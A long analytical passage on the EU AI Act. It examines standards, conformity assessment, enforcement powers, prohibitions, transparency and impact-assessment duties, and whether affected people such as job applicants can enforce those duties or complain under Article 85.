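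The Commission has requested standards in ten areas, including risk management, data quality, human oversight and accuracy, but these are unlikely to supply the missing number. *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a 2024 brief from the Commission's Joint Research Centre, acknowledges that standards may be unable to prescribe accuracy metrics and thresholds for every system. It says they should instead define how a provider selects suitable ones and what evidence the provider must keep. If the standard writers follow this advice, the hiring firm will have a method for choosing and justifying a threshold, but will still choose the threshold itself. An authority that disagreed with the firm's 80% threshold would then face a presumption in the firm's favour, although no public body had approved that figure.

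The standards are late. CEN and CENELEC, the two European standards organisations responsible, set up a joint committee, JTC 21, in June 2021, and the Commission formally requested the standards in May 2023. The European Parliamentary Research Service records that the two organisations missed both the original deadline of April 2025 and the extended deadline of August 2025.

Drafting the standards was difficult partly because existing international standards did not fit the Act. The JRC observed that international AI standards tend to protect the objectives of the organisation using AI, while the Act requires protecting the individuals exposed to it. The Commission found ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation, unsuitable for the same reason, since "risk" has a different meaning there than in the Act. The committees also struggled to agree. Smith's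 *Navigating the AI Act standards maze* describes heated disputes among the hundreds of experts over working methods, participation rules and governance.

One standard, EN 18286 on quality management, now has legal effect. CEN and CENELEC published it in July 2026 (CEN-CENELEC, *EN 18286 in the Spotlight*, 2026). The Commission cited it in the Official Journal on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. The standard supports Article 17, which requires providers to have procedures and clear responsibilities for complying with the Act. Even with exemplary procedures, a firm could still sell a tool that shortlists 30% of men and 18% of women.

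It is also slightly unclear whether the presumption for this standard extends to Article 17. For high-risk systems, the sentence in Article 40 that creates the presumption mentions only the requirements in Section 2 of the chapter, and Article 17 is in Section 3. A paragraph added in 2026 refers to a presumption for both sections, which suggests that the legislators thought it covered Article 17.

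As of October 2026, the other requested standards were still in development, but the postponed high-risk rules will take effect whether or not the standards are ready. Article 41 allows the Commission to write its own "common specifications" as a substitute, which carry the same presumption of conformity. In February 2026 the Commission said it was not planning to do so but might issue guidance to fill the gaps.

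### Who checks the tool before sale

Under the European Commission's *Article 43*, the firm carries out the conformity assessment itself. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* sets out the short procedure. The firm checks that its quality management system complies with Article 17, that its technical documentation shows the tool meets the requirements, and that the design process and the plan for later monitoring match that documentation. It then signs a declaration of conformity, adds a CE mark, which can be digital, and registers the tool in an EU database.

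Providers must use this self-assessment procedure in seven of the eight areas in Annex III, including education and migration. Recital 125 bases this on the experience of existing product certifiers and the different nature of the risks. A laboratory that tests lift brakes, for example, has no special ability to assess discrimination in hiring. The recital limits outside assessment "at least in an initial phase", and Article 43 lets the Commission extend it to these seven areas. Before doing so, the Commission must consider how well self-assessment has worked and whether the outside bodies have enough capacity.

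Biometrics is the exception, because a provider of face recognition may assess its own system only if it has applied harmonised standards or common specifications. Otherwise it must go to a notified body, an outside assessor of the kind that also examines some toys. No published standard yet covers the technical requirements, so as things stand, all biometric providers would need an outside assessor. If police, immigration or asylum authorities are to use the system, the market surveillance authority takes the notified body's place.

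The hiring firm is in an easier position than a toymaker because it may assess itself even if it ignores the harmonised standard or none exists. Recital 125 does not explain why biometrics alone is different. Other recitals warn that inaccurate biometric systems can discriminate by sex, ethnicity or disability, but also that hiring systems can perpetuate discrimination against women. A better explanation may be that an outside assessor can measure how often a program confuses two faces, whereas there is no agreed correct answer for who deserves a job interview.

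A system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which is an unplanned change that affects compliance or a change in the system's intended purpose. If a system continues to learn, changes that the provider described in advance in its documentation do not count as substantial modifications.

### After the sale

The test on 2,000 old applications may not predict what happens in real stores. Article 72 therefore requires the firm to collect and analyse data on the tool's performance throughout its lifetime. Employers may supply some of this data. The Commission must publish guidance with a template for the monitoring plan by September 2027. If the supermarket's figures drift from 22% and 27% back towards 18% and 30%, the firm has to notice this and correct the tool. The Act also requires certain deployers to assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before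 they start using it.

Providers must report serious incidents to the market surveillance authority, normally within 15 days of learning of them. The term covers deaths, serious damage to health or property and, less expectedly for a product law, breaches of obligations under EU law intended to protect fundamental rights. A shortlist that breaks equality law could therefore be a serious incident. According to the articles in Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER IX*, the authority must then inform the public bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as a national equality body, and take appropriate measures within seven days of the notification.

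Reporting works well for incidents that everyone can see, such as a surgical robot injuring a patient. With the hiring tool, the firm would have to conclude from statistics that its own product had contributed to unlawful discrimination, and then report it. A firm that has already judged the gap acceptable has little reason to reach that conclusion.

### Stopping a tool that complies

The authority can also act without a report from the firm. Under Article 79, it must evaluate an AI system if it has sufficient reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. It must pay particular attention to vulnerable groups and cooperate with the equality body or another fundamental rights authority. If it finds the system breaches the Act, it orders the provider to correct, withdraw or recall it, normally within 15 working days. If the provider does nothing, the authority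 can ban the system from its national market. Other member states and the Commission then have three months to object. If none of them does, the other member states must take matching measures.

Article 79 takes its definition of a product presenting a risk from the EU's general law on market surveillance. A product meets that definition if it could harm a protected interest more than is considered "reasonable and acceptable" given its purpose and foreseeable use. The market surveillance authority therefore applies much the same test as the provider did under Article 9(5), but can reach a different answer.

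The hiring firm might have broken no rule. It used representative data, searched for bias, set its threshold in advance and documented everything, but the tool still shortlists 22% of women and 27% of men. Article 82 covers this situation. As worded in RGPD's *Article 82*, it applies where a high-risk system complies with the Act but still presents a risk to fundamental rights or other interests. The authority must consult the fundamental rights body and then require "all appropriate measures" to remove the risk. The firm must correct every copy of the tool on the EU market, not only those in the country that objected. The Commission decides whether the national measure was justified.

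The 2021 proposal expressly mentioned withdrawal and recall at this point. The final text does not, but withdrawal is presumably an appropriate measure if nothing milder removes the risk. Which authority handles the case can depend on who made the tool's language model. Since the 2026 amendments, the Commission's AI Office has had sole responsibility for most systems that run on a general-purpose model from the same company. If the firm had bought its language model from another company, a national authority would be in charge.

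Article 82 is the strongest evidence that passing the required procedure is not enough to satisfy fundamental rights under the Act. Authorities have not yet used this power because the high-risk requirements do not apply yet. An authority that uses it will have to tell a company to change its product even though the company followed every rule, and defend that decision to the Commission and probably in court. Because the law does not set a permitted gap, the authority will also have to explain why a gap of five points is too large. Authorities may therefore prefer to look for an ordinary breach, such as unsuitable data, under Article 79.

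### The dispute over standards bodies

Unelected people write the standards that influence all these judgements. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius wrote in 2021 that the real rule-making under the Act would arguably take place in standardisation. CEN and CENELEC are private organisations whose members are national standards bodies, and their expertise is in areas such as measurement, interoperability and industrial safety. The JRC's brief supports doubts about their competence on fundamental rights, since it lists including these rights in risk assessment among the elements for which existing product standards offer no model.

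The legitimacy of the standards process is a separate concern. In July 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory, which monitors business lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman about how the Commission handles the AI standards. It argued that a few large companies dominated the work. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations and the committees' minutes, and to make consultants name their clients.

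The European Commission answered in February 2026 that it controls both ends of the process, since it writes the request and decides whether to cite the finished standard. A standard has no legal effect until it is cited. Seven Commission officials observe JTC 21 but do not vote or draft. In February 2025 the Commission reviewed all the drafts and found several problems, including the level of detail in the technical requirements. Even after citation, Parliament or a member state can object to a standard, and the Commission can then restrict it or withdraw the citation. The Commission's rejection of ISO/IEC 42001 suggests that it has real control over the standards.

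The Commission wrote that it may not interfere in the technical content of a standard that matches the law. This works if technical content can be separated from law, which is doubtful for a fairness threshold. Under the Commission's review checklist, a standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices and should also avoid interpreting legal requirements. A standard that set the fairness threshold at 80% would come close to interpreting discrimination law, while one that let the firm choose the figure would leave room for choice.

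The courts provide another check. In *James Elliott* (2016), an Irish building contractor sued a supplier over stone that had damaged a building, and the dispute depended partly on a harmonised standard for such material. The Court of Justice held that the standard formed part of EU law and that the Court could interpret it. A national court could therefore ask the Court of Justice what an AI standard means. The judgment did not decide whether the Court could also annul a standard because it protects rights too weakly, and it helps only someone who already has a case before a court.

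Two non-profit organisations asked the Commission for copies of four harmonised standards, most of them on toys. In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), the Court held that an overriding public interest required their disclosure, because people should be able to read rules that have legal effects for them. The Commission takes this to apply only to standards it has cited in the Official Journal. Drafts, minutes and the experts' contributions remain closed, although anyone may comment on a draft during a public consultation. Job applicants will therefore be able to read the standard behind a hiring tool, but they probably won't be able to find out who argued for which clause.

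Four EU-funded organisations take part on behalf of small businesses, consumers, the environment and workers. The consumer organisation, ANEC, has experts in every working group and contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*. The small-business organisation leads the working group on risk management. Equinet, the network of national equality bodies, also takes part, which partly answers the point about competence.

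These organisations have little money for the task. The Commission's operating grants average €1.37 million a year for ANEC and €366,000 for the European Trade Union Confederation, and must cover all their standards work, not just AI. National standards bodies hold the final vote on a European standard. The Commission pointed to a 2025 questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" together made up more than half of JTC 21's experts. It is hard to infer civil society's own share from that combined figure. An independent expert may also be a consultant with industry clients, and the Commission told the Ombudsman that it had no access to the experts' professional affiliations.

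The European Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration, according to its *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026). The decision clears the Commission's handling of the process under the present rules, but it does not settle whether the legislators should have left these questions to standards bodies.

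## Which duties protect people without giving them a claim?

The provider's duties protect job applicants only indirectly, through tests and paperwork. Other parts of the Act protect them more directly. Some ban certain treatment outright, some require companies to tell people about AI systems, and one requires certain deployers to consider who might be harmed before they start using a system. Another law might word such provisions as individual rights, but the AI Act writes them as duties on companies or public bodies and leaves enforcement to an authority.

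People can complain to that authority under Article 85. A court might infer a claim from one of these duties, since *Van Gend en Loos* showed that a law can create a right without using the word. But none of the articles below expressly lets the people it protects demand that a company comply.

### The prohibitions

The GDPR's rule on automated decisions gives data subjects a right not to be subject to them. Article 5 of the AI Act instead lists practices that "shall be prohibited". Most of these bans apply to both providers, who may not sell such a system, and deployers, who may not use it. A company that breaks them risks the Act's highest fine, up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. None of the fine goes to the people affected, such as an employee whose emotions were illegally read by software.

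Article 5's most detailed rules cover live facial recognition by police. According to the text in Osborne Clarke, the police must complete a fundamental rights impact assessment and register the system before a judge or independent authority may approve its use. In urgent cases, they can start before registering the system or getting approval, but must request approval within 24 hours. If approval is refused, they must stop at once and delete the results. They must also report each use to the market surveillance authority and the data protection authority. Article 5 does not require them to tell the people they scanned.

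One sentence in Article 5 resembles an individual guarantee. It forbids any decision with an adverse legal effect on a person based solely on the output of live facial recognition. If the police detained a man because of a false match, he would have good reason to cite it in court. But the article does not specify which court or authority he can turn to, or what he is owed if the police ignored the rule.

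### The ban on intimate images

The two bans added in 2026, on sexual images made without consent and on child sexual abuse material, apply from 2 December 2026. In both cases, the legislators had particular victims in mind. In the recitals of the amending regulation, the European Parliament and Council describe non-consensual intimate material as sexual violence against individuals, especially women. The first ban does not apply if the person depicted has explicitly consented.

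Suppose a man uploads a colleague's holiday photo to an app, which returns a realistic nude picture of her. If the app's purpose is to make such pictures without consent, its provider has broken the ban. The provider of a general image generator has broken it only if such pictures are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the app lacks adequate safeguards, which must include correcting reported misuse. A provider that ignores the woman's report therefore weakens its defence, but the ban does not entitle her to a reply or to have the picture deleted.

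The man may not have broken the Act. The ban on use applies to deployers, and the Act's definition of a deployer leaves out anyone using AI for a personal, non-professional activity. The woman has to rely on another law if she wants to take action against him.

The European Parliament and Council acknowledge this in recital 16, under which the bans are "without prejudice to remedies available under national laws" that protect a person's image, privacy and dignity. This preserves her existing remedies but adds none, so it does not help her if her country's law offers no quick way to get the picture removed. The Act treats the app much like an unsafe toy, in that it is meant to keep the app off the market and leaves the injured person to rely on other laws. A 2024 directive requires member states to criminalise producing and then publishing such pictures where this is likely to cause serious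 harm, but they have until June 2027 to comply.

EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint position with eight other organisations, accepts that the harm is real and severe but criticises the ban. The organisations argue that legislators rushed the ban through in a law meant for technical simplification, although the Act has its own annual procedure for reviewing the prohibitions. They also fear that providers will filter out lawful material, such as sexual health information or images of consenting adults. They mention that victims need redress, among other things, but they object mostly to the ban's scope and how it was adopted.

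### Telling workers and applicants

Article 26(7) protects people who work for a deployer. Suppose the supermarket chain wants a program that assigns shifts according to how fast each cashier scans groceries. The chain must inform the cashiers and their representatives before using it. Recital 92 calls this an "information right", but the article itself only places a duty on the employer. The article does not require the chain to consult the cashiers or get their agreement.

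Article 2 of the Act allows member states to keep or introduce rules that are more favourable to workers, and it also allows collective agreements that do the same. In Germany, for example, an employer with a works council needs its agreement before introducing software that can monitor staff, and the council can go to court if the employer goes ahead without it.

Job applicants have no works council, but Article 26(11) requires deployers of Annex III systems that make or help make decisions about people to inform those people that they are subject to the system. The supermarket chain will therefore have to tell applicants about its ranking tool, as campaigners had wanted.

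The article doesn't specify when the chain must inform applicants or how much it must tell them. Recital 93 adds that the notice should cover the system's purpose, the type of decision and the right to an explanation, but recitals are not binding in the way articles are. A line at the bottom of the job advertisement might therefore be enough. For law enforcement systems, the Act refers to the EU's data protection rules for police, which let member states delay or withhold information, for example to protect an investigation.

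An employer who breaks either duty risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. But an applicant who receives no notice will probably not know there is anything to complain about. The authority would have to find the breach through its own inspections or hear of it from an employee.

Some applicants will never be entitled to a notice under the Act. Both duties start on 2 December 2027, and the exemption for older systems covers deployers as well as providers. According to recital 39, the exemption applies to the type and model, not to the individual copy. If the software firm lawfully sells a single copy of its tool in November 2027, another supermarket chain could buy the same unchanged version in 2029 and use it without telling applicants. EDRi warned that the delay gives providers a reason to put their systems on the market before the deadline.

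### Chatbots, emotion recognition and deepfakes

The transparency duties in Article 50 start earlier than the notices to workers and applicants. The article covers chatbots and synthetic content, and it also requires deployers of emotion recognition or biometric categorisation systems to inform the people exposed to them. A shop that uses cameras to guess whether customers are annoyed must tell them it is doing this. Article 50 is more precise than the duty to notify job applicants, because people must receive the information clearly and no later than their first interaction with the system or exposure to it.

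The disclosure duties have exceptions. A provider need not disclose that a chatbot is a machine if this is obvious to a reasonably attentive person. Police need not tell people about emotion recognition that the law permits for detecting or investigating crime. Publishers must disclose that a text on matters of public interest was written by AI, unless a human has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

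The duty to disclose deepfakes informs viewers, who are not necessarily the people who need protection. If a company publishes a fake video of a local politician taking a bribe, it must disclose that the video is artificial, but this duty doesn't let the politician demand that the company take the video down. For that, she would have to rely on defamation law or rights to her own image. As with the notice to applicants, breaches carry fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover under the Act.

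### The fundamental rights impact assessment

Article 27 requires certain deployers to assess how a high-risk system may affect fundamental rights before they first use it. The duty covers two groups:

- public bodies, and private organisations that provide public services such as education, healthcare or social housing, when they use an Annex III system other than one for critical infrastructure
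- public or private deployers that use AI to assess people's creditworthiness, or to assess risk and set prices in life and health insurance

Lewis, Lasek-Markey and colleagues (2025), in *ADAPT Centre Contribution on Implementation of the EU AI Act*, expected the assessment to be mandatory for most deployers of high-risk systems. This seems too broad, since ordinary private employers such as the supermarket chain are exempt. A public hospital that uses the same ranking tool to recruit nurses does have to carry out the assessment.

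The hospital's assessment must contain six elements. The hospital must describe where in the recruitment process it will use the tool, and for how long and how often. It must identify the groups of people likely to be affected, such as women returning from parental leave or nurses who trained abroad, and the specific risks of harm to them. When identifying those risks, it must take into account the provider's information, which may include the shortlisting rates of 27% for men and 22% for women. It must also describe how staff will oversee the tool and what the hospital will do if the risks materialise, including its arrangements for internal governance and complaints.

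Lewis and colleagues point out that established impact assessments usually deal with one right or a group of related rights, such as data protection or equality. Article 27 appears to call for a review of every right that the system could affect, and there is little experience with reviews this broad. The AI Office must provide a template questionnaire. Its questions will matter a great deal because the article prescribes no method for judging how serious a risk is.

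Article 27 does not require the hospital to consult nurses, applicants or their unions. Recital 96 only suggests that deployers could involve representatives of affected groups where appropriate. Parliament's 2023 text would have required all but smaller deployers to involve such representatives as far as possible and to give the bodies consulted six weeks to respond. It would also have barred deployers from using the system if they could not find a way to mitigate the risks, but the final article does not include this bar.

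When the hospital has finished the assessment, it must notify the market surveillance authority of the results and submit the completed template. It doesn't need the authority's approval to start using the tool. It must update the assessment if circumstances change. In similar cases, it may rely on an earlier assessment, including one by the provider.

Article 27 gives applicants no right to see the document. They may be able to read a summary, because public authorities must include one when they register their use of a system in the EU's public database. Banks and insurers do not have to register, so an applicant who is refused a loan may never see even a summary.

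Enforcement is also weaker than for the notices. The Act's list of duties that carry fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover includes Articles 26 and 50 but not Article 27. Legislators added an item to the list in 2026 but still left Article 27 out. Member states must set penalties for any infringement, so a deployer that skips the assessment can still be punished, but the penalty depends on national law. Each country also decides how far authorities can fine public bodies, the main group that must do these assessments. The AI Office can impose fines for breaches outside the list, but it supervises deployers only if they are the provider or belong to the same corporate group.

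The 2026 amendments let deployers reuse work from the data protection impact assessment, which the GDPR requires for risky uses of personal data. If that assessment already meets one of the obligations in Article 27, the deployer may refer to it or copy the relevant parts. EDRi welcomed the decision to keep the fundamental rights assessment, which industry had wanted to remove or replace. But it fears that deployers will simply refer to the data protection assessment and skip the rest, and it argues that most data protection assessments concentrate on data security in practice.

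Article 27 now lets a deployer reuse earlier work only where that work already meets one of the article's obligations. A hospital that had written two pages on password security, for example, would still have to assess the risk to women applicants. However, the market surveillance authority is the only outside body certain to receive the assessment, so if it does not read carefully, nobody else may notice what is missing.

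### The public database

Under Article 49, providers must register most Annex III systems in an EU database before selling them or putting them into service. Public authorities must also register their own use of these systems, and they may not use one that its provider has not registered. Article 71 requires the Commission to run the database and make most of it public and easy to search. The registration duty is not expressly postponed, but the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027.

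A provider's entry includes the system's purpose, a short description of its data and logic, and in most areas the instructions for use. If the software firm's instructions included results for men and women, a rejected applicant could find the 27% and 22% there. But the applicant would first need to know which tool the supermarket uses. The supermarket does not have to register, and Article 26(11) does not expressly require it to name the tool.

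The database is least useful to people dealing with the police or immigration authorities. Entries for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control go into a restricted section that only the European Commission and certain supervisory authorities can see. These entries contain neither instructions for use nor a summary of the fundamental rights impact assessment. The Irish Human Rights and Equality Commission noted in its *Observations on the draft revised Interpretative Note* (2025) that bodies like itself have no direct access to this section either. It wanted market surveillance authorities to give these bodies summaries or redacted material.

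Providers that declare their Annex III system not to be high-risk must also register it. In 2025 the Commission proposed abolishing this duty. The European networks of equality bodies (Equinet) and human rights institutions (ENNHRI) objected in a joint statement of March 2026, arguing that without registration it would be almost impossible for affected people to check whether a provider was entitled to the exemption. The Dutch human rights institute, the College voor de Rechten van de Mens, forwarded the statement to the Dutch Senate with its *Inbreng College op mondeling overleg Omnibus Digitaal en Omnibus AI* (2026).

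The legislators kept the registration duty but shortened the entry. Providers no longer have to list the countries where the system is available or summarise why they consider it exempt, but they must still identify the condition they rely on. Authorities can request the full reasoning, so the change mainly affects journalists, campaigners and the people the system assesses, who can see that a provider has exempted itself but not its argument for doing so.

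### Equality bodies and Article 77

Applicants who suspect that a ranking tool favours men can ask an equality body for help. Article 77 gives public bodies that enforce fundamental rights, including equality bodies and data protection authorities, access to the documentation companies must keep under the Act. Ireland has designated nine such bodies. If the documents don't show whether a company has broken the law on fundamental rights, the body can ask the market surveillance authority to organise a test of the system. The Irish Human Rights and Equality Commission argued that documents should count as insufficient if, for example, they lack error rates by protected characteristic.

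Article 77 gives the equality body, but not applicants, an enforceable right to information. Applicants cannot use it to make the body request the file, and confidentiality rules limit what the body can pass on to them.

The original Article 77 did not specify whom these bodies had to ask, and IHREC understood it to let them approach providers and deployers directly. Since July 2026, they have had to send requests under the article to the market surveillance authority. The authority must give them access and, where necessary, obtain the material from the company without undue delay. The authority and these bodies must also cooperate closely and assist each other.

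The European Parliament and Council presented the change as a way to reinforce cooperation. In their January 2026 comments on the proposal, the EDPB and the EDPS supported a central point of contact because they expected it to be more efficient. But they wanted the proposal to clarify that market surveillance authorities have an administrative role, passing on requests to companies, and to leave the powers and independence of data protection authorities intact. IHREC welcomed the proposal's extension of access beyond Annex III systems. The final text includes this extension and covers "information" as well as documentation.

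IHREC nonetheless feared that market surveillance authorities could delay, filter or refuse requests. Equinet and ENNHRI shared this concern. In a statement included in the College voor de Rechten van de Mens's submission, they added that the change could conflict with a 2024 directive that guarantees equality bodies effective access to information when they investigate discrimination. They also worried that a duty to assist market surveillance authorities would strain their members' resources and independence.

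The final text addresses part of this criticism. Article 77 expressly preserves these bodies' powers and independence. Under recital 36, they may still approach companies directly if another EU or national law allows it. EDRi considered this better than a complete block on direct access, but still expected friction and delay, especially over systems used by police and migration authorities.

How much an equality body loses therefore depends on its powers under other laws. A body that can already order an employer to hand over documents may lose little, while one without such powers must now rely on the market surveillance authority. "Without undue delay" is not a fixed deadline, and the time for making a claim can be short. In Germany, for example, rejected applicants normally have two months to claim compensation for discrimination.

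In the table, "authority" means the market surveillance authority or, for the systems it supervises, the AI Office.

| Provision | Who owes the duty | Who benefits | Who can enforce it under the Act | Can the beneficiary demand performance under the Act? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 5, original bans | Providers and deployers | People whom AI would manipulate, score, profile or scan | Authority; a judge or independent body also approves live facial recognition | No express claim |
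| Article 5, bans added in 2026 | Providers, and deployers acting professionally | People depicted, including children | Authority | No; recital 16 refers to national remedies |
| Article 26(7), notice at work | Employers | Workers and their representatives | Authority | No express claim; national labour law may provide one |
| Article 26(11), notice of Annex III systems | Deployers whose systems make or assist decisions about people | People subject to those systems | Authority | No express claim |
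| Article 27, impact assessment | Public bodies, private providers of public services, and certain users of AI in credit and insurance | Groups the system may affect | Authority, with penalties mostly left to national law | No; they need not be consulted or shown the full assessment |
| Article 50, transparency | Providers and deployers | Chatbot users, people exposed to emotion recognition, audiences | Authority | No express claim |
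| Articles 49 and 71, database | Providers, public authorities and the Commission | Anyone who searches the database | Authority, as regards registration | They can read public entries but have no express claim to a missing one |
| Article 77, access to documents | Market surveillance authorities | Equality bodies directly, and the people they help indirectly | Equality bodies and similar institutions, by requesting access | The institutions can; the people they help cannot |

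## What does the right to complain in Article 85 give a person?

Article 85 lets people report a breach of the Act even if they cannot enforce its duties themselves. Under its text, which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 85* reproduces, "any natural or legal person having grounds to consider" that someone has infringed the Act may complain to the relevant market surveillance authority. The authority must take the complaint into account in its surveillance work, in accordance with Regulation 2019/1020, the EU's general law on market surveillance, and must handle it under its own procedures. The article has applied since 2 August 2026, and the Omnibus did not change its wording.

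Suppose a call centre uses software that scores the mood in its workers' voices, and one worker finds out. She can complain now, because the ban on emotion recognition at work already applies. The job applicant whom the ranking tool placed 400th is in a weaker position, because the Act's data rules do not start to apply until December 2027. Even if the firm trained its tool on bad data, it cannot infringe those rules before then.

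### Who may complain, and about what

The worker, her union, a journalist, a researcher who has tested the software, and a rival firm may all complain. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded*, a law firm guide, notes that none of them needs a specific interest or legal standing. The GDPR gives the right to complain only to the person whose data are at issue. The AI Act's broader right is an advantage with software that people rarely see, because an outsider can report a system even when the people it harms have never heard of it.

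This breadth may count against complainants in court. If judges ask whether the rule protects identifiable individuals, they may see the right more as a way to send tips to authorities than as a protection for victims, because competitors can complain on the same terms.

The Act does not define "grounds to consider", but the phrase must mean less than proof. A screenshot of the mood scores should be enough. A rejected applicant with only a suspicion will find it harder to meet this standard, because she has no right to see the file containing the test results that could support her complaint.

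The complaint must also concern an infringement of the Act. A complaint that a ranking tool is unfair, without any suggestion that someone broke the Act, does not fit the wording of Article 85. Article 82 does let the authority act against a tool that follows every rule but still disadvantages women, and nothing prevents the authority from using information that an applicant sends in.

### What the authority does with a complaint

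Regulation 2019/1020 was written for goods such as toys and electrical appliances. Its Article 11 requires authorities to decide what to inspect according to risk. Consumer complaints are one of the factors they must consider, along with a company's past record and media reports. Authorities must also have procedures for following up complaints, but they can decide what those procedures contain.

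When the worker's complaint arrives, the authority may therefore open a case at once, hold the complaint until similar ones arrive, or decide that other risks matter more. If it opens a case, it can demand documents from the software firm and the call centre, test the system, order them to stop, and impose a fine. But if the complaint gives the authority sufficient reason to think that the software presents a risk to fundamental rights, it must evaluate the software under Article 79.

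Neither Article 85 nor Regulation 2019/1020 requires the authority to tell the worker about any of this. Neither gives her a right to an acknowledgement, a decision by a certain date, or reasons if the authority drops the matter, though national law may add such rights. Article 18 of Regulation 2019/1020 gives the company more protection. An authority that takes a measure against a company must normally give it at least ten working days to comment beforehand, and must state its grounds and explain how to challenge the measure. The worker is not a party to that procedure. The Act also gives her no right to read the authority's file, and its confidentiality rules protect trade secrets in that file.

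### The GDPR complaint compared

The worker's voice is personal data, so she could also complain to a data protection authority. Article 85 opens with almost the same words as Article 77 of the GDPR, but the rights they give are different.

| | GDPR | AI Act, national authority |
|---|---|---|
| Who may complain | The person whose data are at issue, or a non-profit organisation acting for them | Anyone |
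| Subject | Unlawful processing of that person's data | Any infringement of the Act |
| Where | Any data protection authority, in particular where the person lives or works or where the breach took place | The "relevant" market surveillance authority |
| Examination | The authority must investigate to the extent appropriate | The authority must take the complaint into account |
| News for the complainant | Progress and outcome | None required by the Act |
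| Deadline | Three months for news of progress or outcome | None in the Act |
| Court action if the authority is silent | Yes, Article 78(2) | Only if national law or the Charter provides it |
| Court action against a rejection | Yes, with full review | Only if national law or the Charter provides it |
| Access to the file | No express right in the GDPR itself | No express right |

An authority can comply with the three-month rule by writing that it is still looking into the matter, and many GDPR cases take years. The EU has adopted additional rules for cross-border cases that, from April 2027, will set deadlines for the investigation itself, generally 12 or 15 months.

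The Court of Justice considerably strengthened the GDPR right to complain in joined cases C-26/22 and C-64/22 (2023). German courts had released two people from their remaining debts after insolvency. The public register deleted this information after six months, but the credit agency SCHUFA kept its copy for three years. Both complained to the data protection authority of the state of Hesse, which rejected their complaints. The Court held that the GDPR complaint is a mechanism for protecting people's rights, and that a court must be able to review the authority's decision in full, on the facts as well as the law. It rejected the view, held by some in Germany, that a complaint is like a petition and that a judge can therefore check only whether the authority dealt with it and replied.

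In C-768/21 (2024), the Court limited what a complainant can obtain. An employee of a savings bank had looked at a customer's data several times without permission. The bank disciplined her, and she confirmed in writing that she had not copied the data or passed them on. The customer wanted the Hesse authority to fine the bank, but the authority declined to take any measure. The Court held that an authority that finds a breach need not use its corrective powers if they are not needed to remedy the problem and ensure compliance, for instance because the company has already dealt with it.

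GDPR complainants can therefore insist on an investigation and an answer that a judge can review, but not on a particular penalty. The SCHUFA judgment rested on GDPR articles that have no counterpart in the AI Act. The petition model that the Court rejected for the GDPR describes the text of Article 85 quite well.

### If a national authority does nothing

Suppose the call-centre worker hears nothing from the authority for six months. Parliament proposed an amendment that would have let her take the authority to court after three months, but it was not adopted. She now has to rely on her country's general administrative law, which differs from country to country.

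In Germany, a person can normally sue an authority only if it may have infringed a right of their own. The worker would have to argue that the ban on emotion recognition protects employees individually. She has a good case, because the ban is about people in her position. Her union or a journalist would have a much weaker one. Even if she won, the court would usually tell the authority to reconsider her complaint properly, since a court can order a specific measure only where every other choice would be unlawful. French administrative law makes it easier to bring a case. It generally treats two months' silence on a complaint as a refusal, which someone with a sufficient interest can challenge without proving a right of their own.

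Article 47 of the Charter could reduce these differences, but it guarantees a court remedy only for violations of rights under EU law, and it is hard to say which right the authority violated by not answering. If Article 85 gives the worker only a right to have her complaint taken into account, a judge would check only whether the authority considered it.

She could try to get further with Article 79 by relying on *Janecek* (2008). In that case, a man who lived on Munich's ring road wanted the authorities to draw up an action plan against air pollution, which an EU directive required where pollution might exceed certain limits. The Court of Justice held that people directly affected by such a risk must be able to demand a plan, although the directive did not mention any individual right. The worker could likewise argue that the authority must evaluate the software. The comparison is imperfect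 because a measuring station can show that pollution exceeds a numerical limit, whereas Article 79 depends on whether the authority has "sufficient reason" to see a risk. But the argument is stronger for an outright ban than it would be for the hiring tool's five-point gap, and a court could accept it without deciding what the authority must do after the evaluation.

Article 85 is too new for the Court of Justice to have ruled on it. A national court would probably require an authority to read a complaint from someone directly affected, but it is much less certain that the court would require the authority to act.

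### Complaints to the AI Office

Some complaints have to go to the Commission's AI Office instead. Under Article 75, as the European Parliament and Council rewrote it in 2026, the Office alone supervises AI systems that are part of a very large online platform or search engine, and most systems developed by the same company or group as the general-purpose model they are built on. Exceptions to the second category include systems for products under Annex I, critical infrastructure and the courts.

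National authorities still supervise deployers outside the provider's group. If the mood-scoring software runs on its maker's own general-purpose model, the worker should therefore complain about the maker to the AI Office and about the call centre to the national authority.

The European Commission offers an online complaint tool for these systems. Complainants can write in any official EU language. They must name the country where the incident occurred, describe the alleged infringement in detail, and give their identity and contact details. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, says affected individuals, consumers, companies and public interest organisations can use the tool even if they have no professional link to the company they are reporting.

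After submitting the form, the complainant receives a reference number. The Commission promises to keep the complaint confidential and to tell complainants if it falls outside the Office's remit. If the complainant agrees, the Commission may pass the complaint to a national market surveillance authority or to a body that protects fundamental rights. The tool's main page contains no promise to tell complainants the outcome of a complaint within the Office's remit, though it refers to a separate FAQ for details.

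People who work with AI providers can use a separate channel, described in the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. They can remain anonymous, answer follow-up questions and track their report through a secure inbox. The Commission can evidently keep people informed without knowing who they are, so technical limits do not explain why ordinary complainants get no similar commitment.

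According to PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems*, the tool also lists fewer systems outside the Office's remit than the Act does. It omits certain systems provided by police, border authorities and financial institutions, so someone who relies on it could complain to the wrong authority.

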